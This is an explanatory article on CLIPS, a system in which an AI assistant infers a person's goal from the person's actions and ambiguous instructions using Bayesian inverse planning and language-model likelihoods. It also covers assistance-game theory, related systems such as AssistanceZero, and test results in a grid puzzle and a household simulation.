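# CLIPS: inferring a person's goal from their actions and ambiguous instructions

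## The problem of ambiguous instructions, and the assistance game

People often give instructions that leave out what the listener can work out from the situation. If someone puts three plates on a dinner table and asks, "Could you get the forks and knives?", a good helper brings three of each, even though the person didn't say how many. Cooperative language-guided inverse plan search (CLIPS) is a design for an artificial assistant that handles such requests by interpreting the words together with the person's actions. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Lance Ying, Vikash Mansinghka and Joshua Tenenbaum, then at MIT and Harvard, presented the design and the plates example in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) at AAMAS, a research conference on autonomous agents.

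The principal is a human with a goal, which is a set of end states they want to reach, such as a table laid for three. The assistant is an artificial agent that tries to help but does not know the goal. CLIPS uses the principal's actions so far and any instruction to assign a probability to each goal on a list, then chooses the assistant's next action to have the lowest expected cost given those probabilities. For table setting, the list has twelve goals: plates alone, plates with cutlery, or plates with cutlery and bowls, each for one to four diners. Three plates on the table count against a meal for one or two. The request for cutlery counts against plates alone, and someone laying four places would probably have put out a fourth plate or asked for one. The principal may also want bowls, but that doesn't change the number of forks needed. Zhi-Xuan (2024) adds in *Research Statement* that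 if the person makes the same request before putting out any plates, the assistant stays uncertain about the goal.

### Working back from behaviour to goals

The arithmetic behind this is Bayes' rule. Each goal starts with a prior probability, held before any evidence comes in. The likelihood is the probability of the observed behaviour if that goal were the true one. Multiplying the two for every goal, then rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the posterior, the probability of each goal in the light of the evidence:

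P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

The likelihood is the hard part, because someone has to specify how a person with a given goal would behave. Inverse planning does this with a planning program that works out how a sensible person would pursue each candidate goal. Goals whose plans fit the observed actions then become more probable. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), a later paper from the same group, explains that the method gets its name because the observer has to simulate the plans in order to reason backwards from them.

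CLIPS plans using Q-values. Here, a Q-value is the estimated cost of reaching the goal if the players take a given action now, so lower is better. (In much of the literature, Q-values measure reward, so higher is better.) A Boltzmann policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(−β × Q), where β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0, the person acts at random. As β grows, the person becomes more likely to choose the action with the lowest Q-value.

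In an example with invented numbers, a person stands in a corridor with a red gem at the left end and a blue gem at the right. If the person steps left, the total cost of reaching the red gem is 5 and the total cost of reaching the blue gem is 7. Stepping right reverses these costs. With β = 1, someone who wants the red gem steps left with probability 0.88, and someone who wants the blue gem does so with probability 0.12. An observer who starts with even odds therefore assigns red a probability of 0.88 after one step left and 0.98 after a second such step. With β = 0.1, the first step would raise it only to 0.55. A higher β means the observer assumes people are more rational, so it becomes confident in a goal sooner, whether or not that goal is the right one.

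A Boltzmann policy allows for random slips but not for other kinds of imperfect rationality. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses the same model, a common choice in the field, and acknowledges this limitation.

An assistant can interpret words in the same way as actions. Pragmatic interpretation uses the speaker's situation and aims, as well as the literal content, to work out what an utterance means. Doors, Keys and Gems, one of the two settings used to test CLIPS, is a grid puzzle in which coloured keys open doors that guard four gems. The principal asks "Can you pass me the red key?" when the grid holds three red keys. A literal assistant might fetch any of them, while a pragmatic one fetches the key that fits the route the principal is already taking. To interpret the request, CLIPS uses a language model to estimate how probable that request would be under each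 plan the principal might have.

Two earlier systems from the group did parts of this. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced sequential inverse plan search, which infers one agent's goal from its movements. Older methods generally needed a full solution for every possible goal before they could evaluate a single action. The 2020 system instead assumes that people plan a limited distance ahead, act, and plan again, so the observer only has to plan that far too. This assumption also lets the system infer goals from plans that fail. In one puzzle, an agent uses its only key on a nearby door and can then never reach the blue gem, but the system still identifies the blue gem as the goal. However, the system did not use language or help the agent.

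In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) used instructions as well as actions to infer a team's goal. They wrote 20 short scenes in which a human and a robot cooperate in the gem puzzle, and compared their program's guesses with those of 120 people who watched the same scenes, half of whom saw the instructions. The program's guesses correlated closely with the human ones (R = 0.96), and instructions made the inference faster and more certain. That program only observed the team, whereas CLIPS is part of the team and has to act before it is sure of the goal.

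### The assistance game

The standard description of that position comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). An assistance game, called a CIRL game in the paper, has two players, a human and a robot, who act in the same world over a series of steps. Both receive the same reward at each step, and the reward depends on the state of the world, both players' actions, and a hidden parameter θ that stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a prior probability distribution over it and has to learn the rest from what the human does.

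Sharing the reward gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In one of their examples, a human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the human values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49, she would make two paperclips when working alone. A robot that watches this and assumes she was ignoring it learns that she prefers paperclips, but not how slight the preference is, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own output, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. Her best choice therefore changes when the robot is there to learn from it, and a robot that assumes people act as experts working alone cannot explain the change.

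CLIPS plays a variant that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a language-augmented goal assistance game. It adds a set of utterances, any of which the human may produce at any step. The hidden parameter consists of a goal and a cost function, which gives the effort each action takes for each player. The cost function matters because people differ in how much work they want to hand over. In the gem puzzle, CLIPS considers four possible cost functions, and in all of them the cost of picking up a key is 5 for the human and 1 for the robot. This explains why a person might ask the robot for a key that they could have fetched more quickly themselves.

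The ideal solution to such a game is an optimal joint policy, meaning a pair of rules (one for each player) that together earn the most reward on average. Finding one takes a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the two-player problem reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem for one decision-maker who cannot see the whole state of the world. This makes it much easier to solve than cooperative games in general, but the single decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who must tell the human what to do for every goal the human might have. With five possible moves and four gems, the coordinator must choose among 5⁴, or 625, sets of instructions at each step. With five moves and twelve table settings, there are about 244 million.

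Recent theory confirms that the difficulty lies partly in the problem itself. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified game in which each round consists of one human action and one reply. They gave the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee. In the long run, these methods achieve at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of the reward of the best fixed joint policy. They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

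Equilibrium solutions also require a lot of reasoning from the human. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe this reasoning in levels. At the lowest level, a person acts as if alone, and a naive robot takes that person's actions at face value. At the next level, a person foresees the naive robot's interpretation and chooses actions to steer it, and a more sophisticated robot expects to be steered. Their block-building example shows how the higher levels help. The human wants one of two shapes, and at the half-built stage placing a block at the side is the only good move for shape A but one of two equally good moves for shape B. The naive robot therefore considers a side move at most twice as likely under A as under B. If it initially gives A a 25 per cent probability, the side move raises that to at most 40 per cent, so the robot completes B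 whatever the person does. A robot that expects teaching takes the side move to mean A, since a person who wanted B could have built upwards instead.

For the class of games they define, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that this short ladder yields an exact solution that takes little computation, so the problem is not always intractable. But the solution is optimal only if the human also follows it. This is Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' second reason for avoiding equilibria, since the theory may assume more strategic skill than people have.

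### How CLIPS simplifies the game

CLIPS simplifies the problem by fixing a model of how the human behaves, rather than optimising the human's behaviour too. The assistant can then treat the human as a part of the environment whose behaviour depends on a hidden goal. This leaves a POMDP for the assistant alone, which is much smaller than the coordinator's and can be solved approximately.

CLIPS also simplifies the problem by assuming that the principal plans for both parties at once. The principal computes a joint policy that specifies what each should do to reach the goal, then carries out the human part and expects the assistant to carry out the other. Psychologists call the underlying capacity joint intentionality, in which people who cooperate direct their actions at a shared goal and assume their partners are doing the same. The assistant can then infer which joint plan would explain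 the principal's behavior, without modeling what the principal believes about the assistant's beliefs about the principal, and so on.

Ying and colleagues, who had already modelled the team as a single mind, raise an objection themselves: if both parties share the plan, why would the principal say anything? They defend the model as an approximation that takes less computation than the full regress, and as a plausible account of how a team member thinks, who asks what "we" must want, given what we have done and said so far, and then works towards that.

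The drawback is that the assistant's help can only be as good as its fixed model of the human. By definition, the principal in CLIPS communicates through speech and never chooses an action to teach the assistant something. If someone takes a detour to point something out, the assistant will assume they are careless or want something else. A tie between two goals, as in the block example, can also last until the principal speaks.

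### Training an assistant at scale

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, also fix a human model and solve the resulting POMDP, but they do it by training a neural network. They test their assistant in a Minecraft building game. The human player sees the blueprint of a house, but the assistant does not, and the two build the house together on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells with ten block types. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues list CLIPS among earlier work on small grids with around ten or fewer possible goals.

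AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by searching ahead through possible moves. This search requires predicting each move's reward and what happens next, and in an assistance game both depend on the human's hidden goal. Its neural network therefore also learns to predict which block belongs in each cell and what the human will do next, and the search uses these predictions. With a simulated human, the assistant built 27 per cent of the house and cut the human's building actions from 200 to 158. The best version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, built 7 per cent.

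Sixteen people then each built a house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's 1.7 and the expert's 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it responded to corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others like them.

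Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants against eight different human models. The worst assistants came from the two models that treat people as rational or Boltzmann-rational, and the best came from models that combine planning with imitation of recorded human play. The rational models were too good at the game. One finished 79 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 per cent. CLIPS has some protection against this error because it estimates β along with the goal, so it can infer that a principal often makes mistakes. But changing β would not capture a habit, such as always building the walls before the floor.

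The Minecraft game doesn't involve language, so AssistanceZero has no way to interpret a request for forks and knives. It also had to be trained with a collection of house designs and 18 recorded sessions of human play. CLIPS needs no task-specific training, but its designers have to write out the possible goals and the rules of the world by hand.

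## How CLIPS infers a goal from actions and words

CLIPS is built around a generative model, a program that simulates the principal's behaviour. In the simulation, the principal picks a goal, makes a plan, acts, and perhaps says something, and then the world changes. To infer a goal, CLIPS works backwards from the observed actions and words to the goals under which the program was likely to produce them.

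### From a goal to an action

The program first draws a goal at random, with every goal equally likely. The gem puzzle has four goals, one for each gem, and the household has 6 or 12, depending on the scenario. In the puzzle, the program also draws one of the four cost functions, which makes 16 combinations of goal and cost function. The cost functions assign a cost of 1 or 5 to the robot unlocking a door, and 1 or 2 to the human walking.

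The program then computes a joint policy for that goal. This is a Boltzmann policy over pairs of actions, one for each player:

π(aʰ, aʳ | s) = exp(−β Q(s, aʰ, aʳ)) / Σ exp(−β Q(s, bʰ, bʳ))

In this formula, s is the current state, aʰ is the human's action, aʳ is the assistant's action, and Q is the Q-value of taking those two actions. The sum runs over every pair of actions (bʰ, bʳ) available to them, so the probabilities add up to one. To keep the number of pairs small, the players take turns, and one does nothing while the other acts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that this still allows the best plan.

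CLIPS considers 33 values of β between 1/8 and 32 rather than fixing one in advance. For each goal, it tracks how well each value explains the principal's actions so far. It computes the probability of the next action by averaging over the values, weighted by how plausible each has become. The same actions can therefore suggest that the principal is careless if they have one goal and efficient if they have another.

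The formula also needs Q-values, which take a lot of computation. A state of the puzzle records where both players are, which keys they hold and which doors are open, so even a small grid has a huge number of states. CLIPS therefore uses real-time heuristic search, which estimates Q-values only around the current state. From each state one move away, it explores routes towards the goal, starting with the most promising. It ranks routes by the cost so far plus a quick underestimate of the remaining cost. In the puzzle, that underestimate comes from the shortest network linking the keys and doors that the goal requires. The search stops when it reaches the goal or has examined 2¹⁸ states (about 262,000). The Q-value of a move is the cost of the move plus the estimated cost of reaching the goal from the state it leads to.

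Each search also improves the estimates for the next one. If the best route found has an estimated total cost of 10, and the search reached a state at a cost of 3, the remaining cost from that state must be at least 7. CLIPS stores that estimate and starts from it in the next search. With this and other shortcuts, such as ignoring keys that the goal doesn't require, CLIPS could plan for both players in close to real time on most steps.

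In VirtualHome, the same search was sometimes slow with a large search limit and gave unstable Q-values with a small one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues replaced it with a formula that gives a lower bound on the remaining cost by counting the items still to collect and the movements still to make. The formula requires no search and gave steadier results, but they had to derive it by hand for these tasks.

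After the principal acts and perhaps speaks, the world moves to its next state. The rules for this last step don't depend on the principal's goal, so the step provides no evidence about what that goal is.

### From a plan to a sentence

At each step, the simulated principal speaks with a fixed probability, so CLIPS can't infer anything about the goal from silence. In the 2023 program by Ying and colleagues, people were likely to speak if the plan contained something for the robot to do and unlikely to speak otherwise, so silence was a sign that the person could manage alone.

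If the principal speaks, the program runs the joint policy forward a set number of steps to get a list of planned actions. It then keeps only the salient ones, which people are likely to mention. In the puzzle, these are picking up keys, handing them over and unlocking doors, along with the colours of the keys and doors. In the household, they are fetching items, along with the type of item. The command is a random subset of these actions, with up to three in the puzzle or four in the household.

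Choosing a subset of the salient actions allows for partial instructions. Ying and colleagues' program put every salient action into the instruction, whereas a CLIPS principal who needs two red keys may ask for only one. The limit on the subset's size reflects the effort of speaking. Selecting the details at random is a rough model of conversation, since a considerate speaker would mention the most useful ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out some of what good speakers do.

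The program then removes the names of particular objects. "The robot hands key 2 to the human", where key 2 is red, becomes "you hand me a key, where the key is red". Plans that use different red keys can therefore lead to the same command, and the words alone are not enough to distinguish them.

In the household, CLIPS has to allow for people who hand over all the remaining work, even when sharing it would be quicker. It does this by assuming, when it looks ahead for items an instruction might mention, that the principal will collect nothing more, rather than by using several cost functions. The principal might then ask for any of the remaining items.

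CLIPS uses a language model to calculate the probability of the sentence the principal actually said, given the command, not to write a reply or choose an action. The model's prompt contains examples of commands paired with sentences, 18 for the puzzle and 12 for the household, followed by the command in question. In one example, the human picks up a blue key and the robot unlocks a green door, and the matching sentence is "I'm getting the blue key, can you open the green door?" The probability of the principal's sentence is the product of the probabilities of its successive words, each given the words before it. CLIPS does this with probcomp's *GenGPT3.jl*, a software library that lets a program specify an output and get back its probability. *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, Zhi-Xuan's 2025 doctoral thesis, describes this as using language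 models as likelihood functions.

CLIPS never learns which command the principal had in mind, so it adds up the possibilities:

P(u | π) = Σ P(u | c) × P(c | π)

Here u is the utterance, π is the joint policy, and the sum runs over every command c that the policy could produce.

Some invented numbers show how the sum works. Suppose one plan has two salient actions for the robot, fetching a red key and unlocking a blue door. There are three possible commands (the key, the door or both), each with a probability of 1/3. The principal says, "Can you get the red key?" The language model gives this sentence a probability of 0.06 under the key command, 0.0001 under the door command and 0.003 under the command for both, so its probability under the plan is about 0.021. Under a second plan, the red key is the only thing to ask for, so the probability is 0.06. The request therefore favours the second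 plan by almost three to one, because someone with the first plan would often have mentioned the door.

### Why the assistant ignores its own actions

The joint policy gives probabilities for the assistant's actions as well as the principal's. An outside observer of the team should use both sets of actions as evidence of the goal, as Ying and colleagues' program did. An assistant that is part of the team will misjudge the goal if it also treats its own actions as evidence.

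Suppose the principal can reach the red gem alone but needs help to reach the blue one. At each turn, the assistant waits with probability 0.8 under the joint policy for the red gem and 0.2 under the one for the blue gem (these numbers are again invented). The assistant doesn't know the goal, so it waits. If it counts its own waiting as evidence, the odds on red rise from 1:1 to 4:1 after one turn and 64:1 after three. It becomes almost certain that the principal doesn't need help, even if the principal's own actions favored neither gem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that some earlier models of cooperation update their beliefs this way.

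Their solution uses the do-operator, a notation from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It marks a variable as set by an intervention, which means that the variable's value is no longer evidence about its usual causes. A falling barometer is a sign of a storm, for example, but not if someone has pushed the needle down by hand. The assistant chose its own actions, so they say nothing about the plan in the principal's head. With those actions marked, the posterior is:

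P(g, π | evidence) ∝ P(g, π) × Πₜ [ P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aʰₜ₋₁, aʳₜ₋₁) × P(uₜ, dₜ | sₜ, π) × P(aʰₜ | sₜ, π) ]

The symbol Πₜ means the bracketed terms are multiplied together over all time steps, g is the goal, and dₜ records whether the principal spoke. For an outside observer, the last term would be P(aʰₜ, aʳₜ | sₜ, π), the probability of both players' actions, but CLIPS includes only the probability of the human's actions.

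The assistant's actions still appear in the first term because they change the world, and the principal's response to those changes is evidence about the principal's goal. If the assistant unlocks a door and the principal walks past it, the gems behind that door become less likely goals.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also give a justification that doesn't depend on causal theory. The assistant chooses its actions with a different policy from the one it attributes to the principal, so it has no reason to score those actions as if the principal's policy had produced them.

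### Updating the probabilities

CLIPS keeps a list of hypotheses, each made up of a goal, a cost function where these vary, and a policy. Every hypothesis has a weight. After each step, CLIPS does the following for every hypothesis:

1. It searches from the current state to refine the policy's Q-values.
2. It multiplies the weight by the probability of the new state, and by the probability that the principal would speak or stay silent.
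3. If the principal spoke, it multiplies the weight by P(u | π).
4. It multiplies the weight by the probability of the principal's action.

CLIPS then divides each weight by the total so that the weights add up to one. The probability of a goal is the sum of the weights of the hypotheses that contain it. Because CLIPS goes through every hypothesis rather than a random sample, the only approximations are in the model and the estimated Q-values.

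In an invented example, the principal wants one of three gems, A, B or C, each equally likely at the start. The principal walks in a direction consistent with wanting A or B, then asks for a red key, which would help in getting either A or C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the actions | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Probability of the utterance | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Posterior from actions alone | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
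| Posterior from words alone | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Posterior from both | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

To combine the evidence, CLIPS multiplies the first two rows, which gives 0.030, 0.006 and 0.010. It then divides each product by their sum, 0.046, to get the last row. The actions fit A and B equally well, and the words fit A and C equally well, so A is the only gem that fits both.

CLIPS assumes that the actions and the words are independent once the plan is fixed. Multiplying their probabilities is correct only under this assumption. Real speakers may break it by leaving out whatever their movements have already made obvious.

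### How reliable the language model's probabilities are

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues took the utterance probabilities from two OpenAI models, curie for the puzzle and *davinci-002* for the household. Both are base models, trained only to predict text. According to OpenAI's *davinci-002* page, such models have no training in following instructions. Ying and colleagues had already used curie because they found its probabilities reasonably calibrated and didn't need a model that writes well.

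Chat models are trained further to follow instructions and give answers people like. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoided them for CLIPS because this training can make a model overconfident and cause mode collapse, in which it concentrates on a few outputs. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the first stage of training teaches a model to match the whole range of text people write, but in the later stage a model can maximise its reward by putting all its probability on the highest-rated answer. CLIPS needs a model of how people talk, and people ask for a red key in many ways. If the model puts nearly all its probability on one polite phrasing, "grab us that red one" will have a tiny probability under every command, and the differences between those probabilities may mean very little.

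More recent measurements support the choice of base models. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 on reworded questions. The base version was well calibrated on individual wordings, while the chat version's answers depended more on the wording. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) found that instruction tuning made models' output less varied and the models worse at predicting real text, with larger effects in larger models. The second result is more relevant to CLIPS, which relies on predicting what a person would say.

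The problem may come from the kind of further training, not from further training itself. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models' outputs can be too varied or too uniform, and that training on examples can correct either fault. A model trained on transcripts of people giving instructions might therefore work better in CLIPS than a base model.

Spread-out probabilities also have a drawback. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues switched to a tuned model, text-davinci-002, for a comparison program that interprets instructions without considering the principal's plan. This program had many more commands to choose between, and the tuned model put more of the probability on the intuitively correct ones.

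The work can no longer be repeated exactly because OpenAI had shut down curie by January 2024. OpenAI also scheduled davinci-002 for shutdown on 28 September 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. The suggested replacements, gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-5-mini, are not base models.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), which Zhi-Xuan co-wrote, raises a more basic objection. It warns that language models' probabilities often depend on features unrelated to meaning, such as typos and text length. The paper's own assistant, REVOIR, has a language model rate from 0 to 10 how well each possible intention fits the conversation, then converts the ratings into weights.

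CLIPS has some protection from this problem because it compares the same sentence across different plans. If a typo made the request in the three-gem example ten times less probable under every goal, the posterior would not change. But the typo could distort the result if it affected some goals more than others. If it cut the request's probability under A from 0.05 to 0.01 and left the others alone, A's posterior would fall from 0.65 to 0.27 and C would lead with 0.45. Long sentences make this worse because small errors multiply. If each of 20 words is 10 per cent more probable under one command than another for no good reason, the whole sentence is 6.7 times more probable.

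Ratings avoid this multiplication, but they distinguish less sharply between plans. A rating of 10 counts only ten times as much as a rating of 1, while a sentence can easily be thousands of times more probable under one plan than under another. Ratings also aren't probabilities of what a speaker would do, so there is less reason to expect them to combine correctly with evidence from actions.

### What the designers build by hand

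The language model lets CLIPS handle varied phrasing, but people have to write most of the system around it. They supply the list of goals, and any goal not on the list has a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. They also describe each world in the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation for a world's objects, the available actions, and each action's requirements and effects. The code that Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues released uses the same general planning and inference software for the puzzle and the household, but each has its own world description, utterance model and planner configuration.

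The rules about speech are also hand-written. Someone has to decide which actions are salient, and a request about anything else, such as "go round the other way", matches no command. The designers also discard commands they consider unlikely. In the puzzle, these include commands with more than two types of action, commands in which only the speaker acts, and commands that mention both picking up and handing over the same key. In the household, they exclude all commands that mention an action by the speaker, because their test instructions contained none. That version therefore has no command matching "I'll get the plates, you get the forks", although the puzzle version can handle the equivalent request about keys.

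Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest ways to automate some of this. A program could learn which actions are salient, either from recorded speech or by working out which actions most distinguish a particular goal. A language model could translate an instruction directly into a much wider range of commands, so there would be no need to list and prune them. General-purpose planning methods could supply the lower bound on cost that the researchers derived by hand for the household.

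## How CLIPS chooses its actions, and how it did in tests

CLIPS often has to act before it is sure of the goal. It uses a shortcut called QMDP, which averages each action's cost over the hypotheses and takes the cheapest:

best aʳ = argmin Σᵢ wᵢ × Qᵢ(s, aʰ, aʳ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of hypothesis i, Qᵢ is the Q-value under that hypothesis's policy, and argmin gives the assistant's action aʳ that makes the sum smallest. The players take turns, so the assistant already knows the human's action aʰ.

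### Acting without knowing the goal

In the three-gem example, the principal's movements and request left gem A with a probability of 0.65, B with 0.13 and C with 0.22. Suppose the assistant can fetch either of two red keys, with these invented costs:

| | A | B | C | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.22 | |
| Cost with key 1 | 10 | 14 | 30 | 14.9 |
| Cost with key 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12.0 |

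CLIPS takes key 2, although key 1 is better for the most likely goal, A. Key 1 saves 2 if the principal wants A but wastes 18 if the principal wants C. Key 1 would become the better choice only if A's probability rose to about 0.86 and the ratio of B's probability to C's stayed the same.

Another approach is to draw one goal at random from the posterior and act as if it were certain. That assistant would have a 65 per cent chance of taking key 1, and its expected cost would be 13.9. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the two approaches on their test problems. In one puzzle, the principal asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two, Door 2 and Door 3. Door 2 is on the most efficient route to the blue gem, the most likely goal according to CLIPS, but opening it puts the green gem out of reach. Door 3 leads to both gems. QMDP opens Door 3, while goal sampling chooses Door 2 66 per cent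 of the time.

Goal sampling made plans 9 per cent longer across all the puzzle problems and 22 per cent longer across all the household ones. It did better in one puzzle problem where CLIPS had inferred the wrong goal, because it sometimes picked the right one by chance.

The protection against dead ends is limited because CLIPS, to save time, ignores any hypothesis with a weight below 0.02 when it chooses an action. Each goal in the puzzle comes with four cost functions, so if the cut-off applies to each combination of goal and cost function separately, a goal with a probability of almost 8 per cent could be left out of the average.

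QMDP also lets the assistant help when it cannot tell the goals apart. In another puzzle, the principal asks for a yellow key while walking to a red one, and any of three gems on the left could be the goal. The yellow key on the left would help whichever gem is the goal, so CLIPS fetches it.

The "MDP" in the name stands for Markov decision process, a decision problem in which nothing relevant is hidden. Each Q-value comes from a plan for a known goal, so averaging them amounts to assuming that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action. This saves the assistant from planning for every way its beliefs might change, but it also means that CLIPS assigns no value to gaining information, for example by asking a question.

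### The test problems

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 problems in Doors, Keys and Gems and 25 in VirtualHome. In a typical problem, the principal takes some actions and gives an instruction, and the assistant must then help. The researchers based the situations on communication they had seen in exploratory studies with people. In Doors, Keys and Gems, some instructions are ambiguous, such as a request for "the red key" when there are several. Others are partial, such as a request for one key when the principal needs two. Some also announce what the principal is about to do. Each of these puzzles has only one instruction, because a second would have made the goal obvious.

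The household problems cover setting a table, preparing a salad or stew, and serving drinks. The instructions leave out the number of items ("Can you help with these plates?") or their type ("Can you get two glasses?"). In ten of these problems, the principal speaks more than once, as in "Can you get the plates?" followed by "Bring the bowls too!"

For the rest of each problem, a simulated principal worked with the assistant. The principal followed a prepared plan where it could and a near-optimal joint plan otherwise. If the assistant's behaviour became ten times more probable under random action than under a joint plan for the true goal, the principal stopped cooperating and planned alone. The simulated principal is close to the one CLIPS assumes, so the tests don't measure how well CLIPS works with people who plan differently.

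In the main tests, CLIPS stopped updating its probabilities after receiving the instruction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose this to match what their human raters saw. The 100 raters, recruited in the United States, each watched 15 of the 30 puzzles, so each puzzle got 50 ratings. They ticked every gem that seemed a likely goal, then the keys or doors that the robot should deal with. They earned bonuses for accuracy, but the bonus for including the right gem shrank as they ticked more gems. No one rated the household problems.

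### The methods compared with CLIPS

Two of the comparison methods are CLIPS with part of the evidence removed. The actions-only version ignores what the principal says, much like the group's 2020 system, and the words-only version ignores the principal's actions. Both choose actions with QMDP, as CLIPS does, so any difference from CLIPS comes from the missing evidence.

The literal listener lists the commands the assistant could carry out in the current state and uses a language model to score how well the instruction fits each one, without considering goals or plans. In the puzzle, one variant picks at random among the objects that match the command, and another picks whichever is quickest to deal with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made its task easier by removing the principal's own part from joint instructions, so "I'm getting the red key, can you get the blue key?" became "Can you get the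 blue key?" But they also stopped it from helping further once it had carried out the command. In the puzzle, only the principal could move after that. Its long plans are therefore due partly to this restriction and partly to its misreadings.

The last comparison was with GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images. It received the raters' instructions and the last frame of the animation they watched, and had to name the goal and the keys or doors to deal with. The prompt contained no worked examples, and the model answered each puzzle once.

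### Results

Precision is the share of the assistant's choices of keys, doors or household items that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct choices that it made. Plan length is relative to CLIPS, so 1.26 means 26 per cent longer than with CLIPS. The last two columns give the correlation with the raters' average answers about the goal and about how to help.

| Puzzle | Probability of true goal | Precision | Recall | Plan length | Goal correlation | Help correlation |
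|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Human raters | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – | – | – |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Literal, quickest match | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 | – | 0.47 |
| Literal, random match | – | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.54 | – | 0.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – | 0.10 | 0.11 |

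| Household | Probability of true goal | Precision | Recall | Plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| Literal listener | – | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.48 |

These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. GPT-4V's recall was 0.26 in the conference proceedings and is 0.37 in the corrected version.

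Random guessing among four gems would give the true goal a probability of 0.25, so the actions-only version and GPT-4V did little better than chance. Even a perfect reasoner would score below 1, because in some problems several goals fit equally well. Words were more informative than actions, but using both was clearly better than using either alone. For example, when the principal asks for "this door" while standing equally close to two doors, the request is ambiguous, and CLIPS uses the principal's route to choose between them.

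CLIPS also helped well when it was unsure of the goal. In the household tests, it gave the true goal an average probability of only 0.63, yet it fetched every item that was needed. It sometimes fetched unneeded items too, so its precision was 0.87.

CLIPS scored 0.74 on inferring the true goal and the human raters scored 0.67, but the difference is only about one standard error, and the raters ticked boxes instead of giving probabilities. CLIPS had a larger lead in choosing how to help. But those choices were graded against the optimal ones, which favors a program that searches for optimal plans, and a rater who understood the request could still lose marks by planning the route badly.

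The correlations are better evidence that CLIPS interprets requests as people do. The median rater's answers correlated with the group average at 0.85 for goals and 0.87 for help. CLIPS correlated more strongly with that average on both measures, although a single rater's answers contain slips that averaging removes.

### When the assistant keeps watching

In the main tests, each assistant stopped learning after the instruction. This severely handicapped the actions-only version, which had often seen only a few steps by then and could not use any later ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore repeated the tests in an appendix with assistants that updated their probabilities throughout, and the results change how much of CLIPS's advantage one should attribute to language.

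| | Precision, fixed | Precision, updating | Plan length, fixed | Plan length, updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle: CLIPS | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Puzzle: actions only | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.68 | 1.15 |
| Household: CLIPS | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Household: actions only | 0.61 | 0.84 | 1.30 | 1.03 |

The actions-only version improved sharply. In the puzzle, its plans became shorter than those of the words-only version, whose plan length stayed at 1.26 because the principal said nothing more. In the household, its plans were about as short as those of CLIPS.

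CLIPS's own household average rose to 1.12 because of a single livelock, in which the assistant and the simulated principal kept responding to each other without making progress. If the other 24 plans were the same length as before, the plan with the livelock must have been about four times as long. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that CLIPS was otherwise slightly more helpful when it kept updating.

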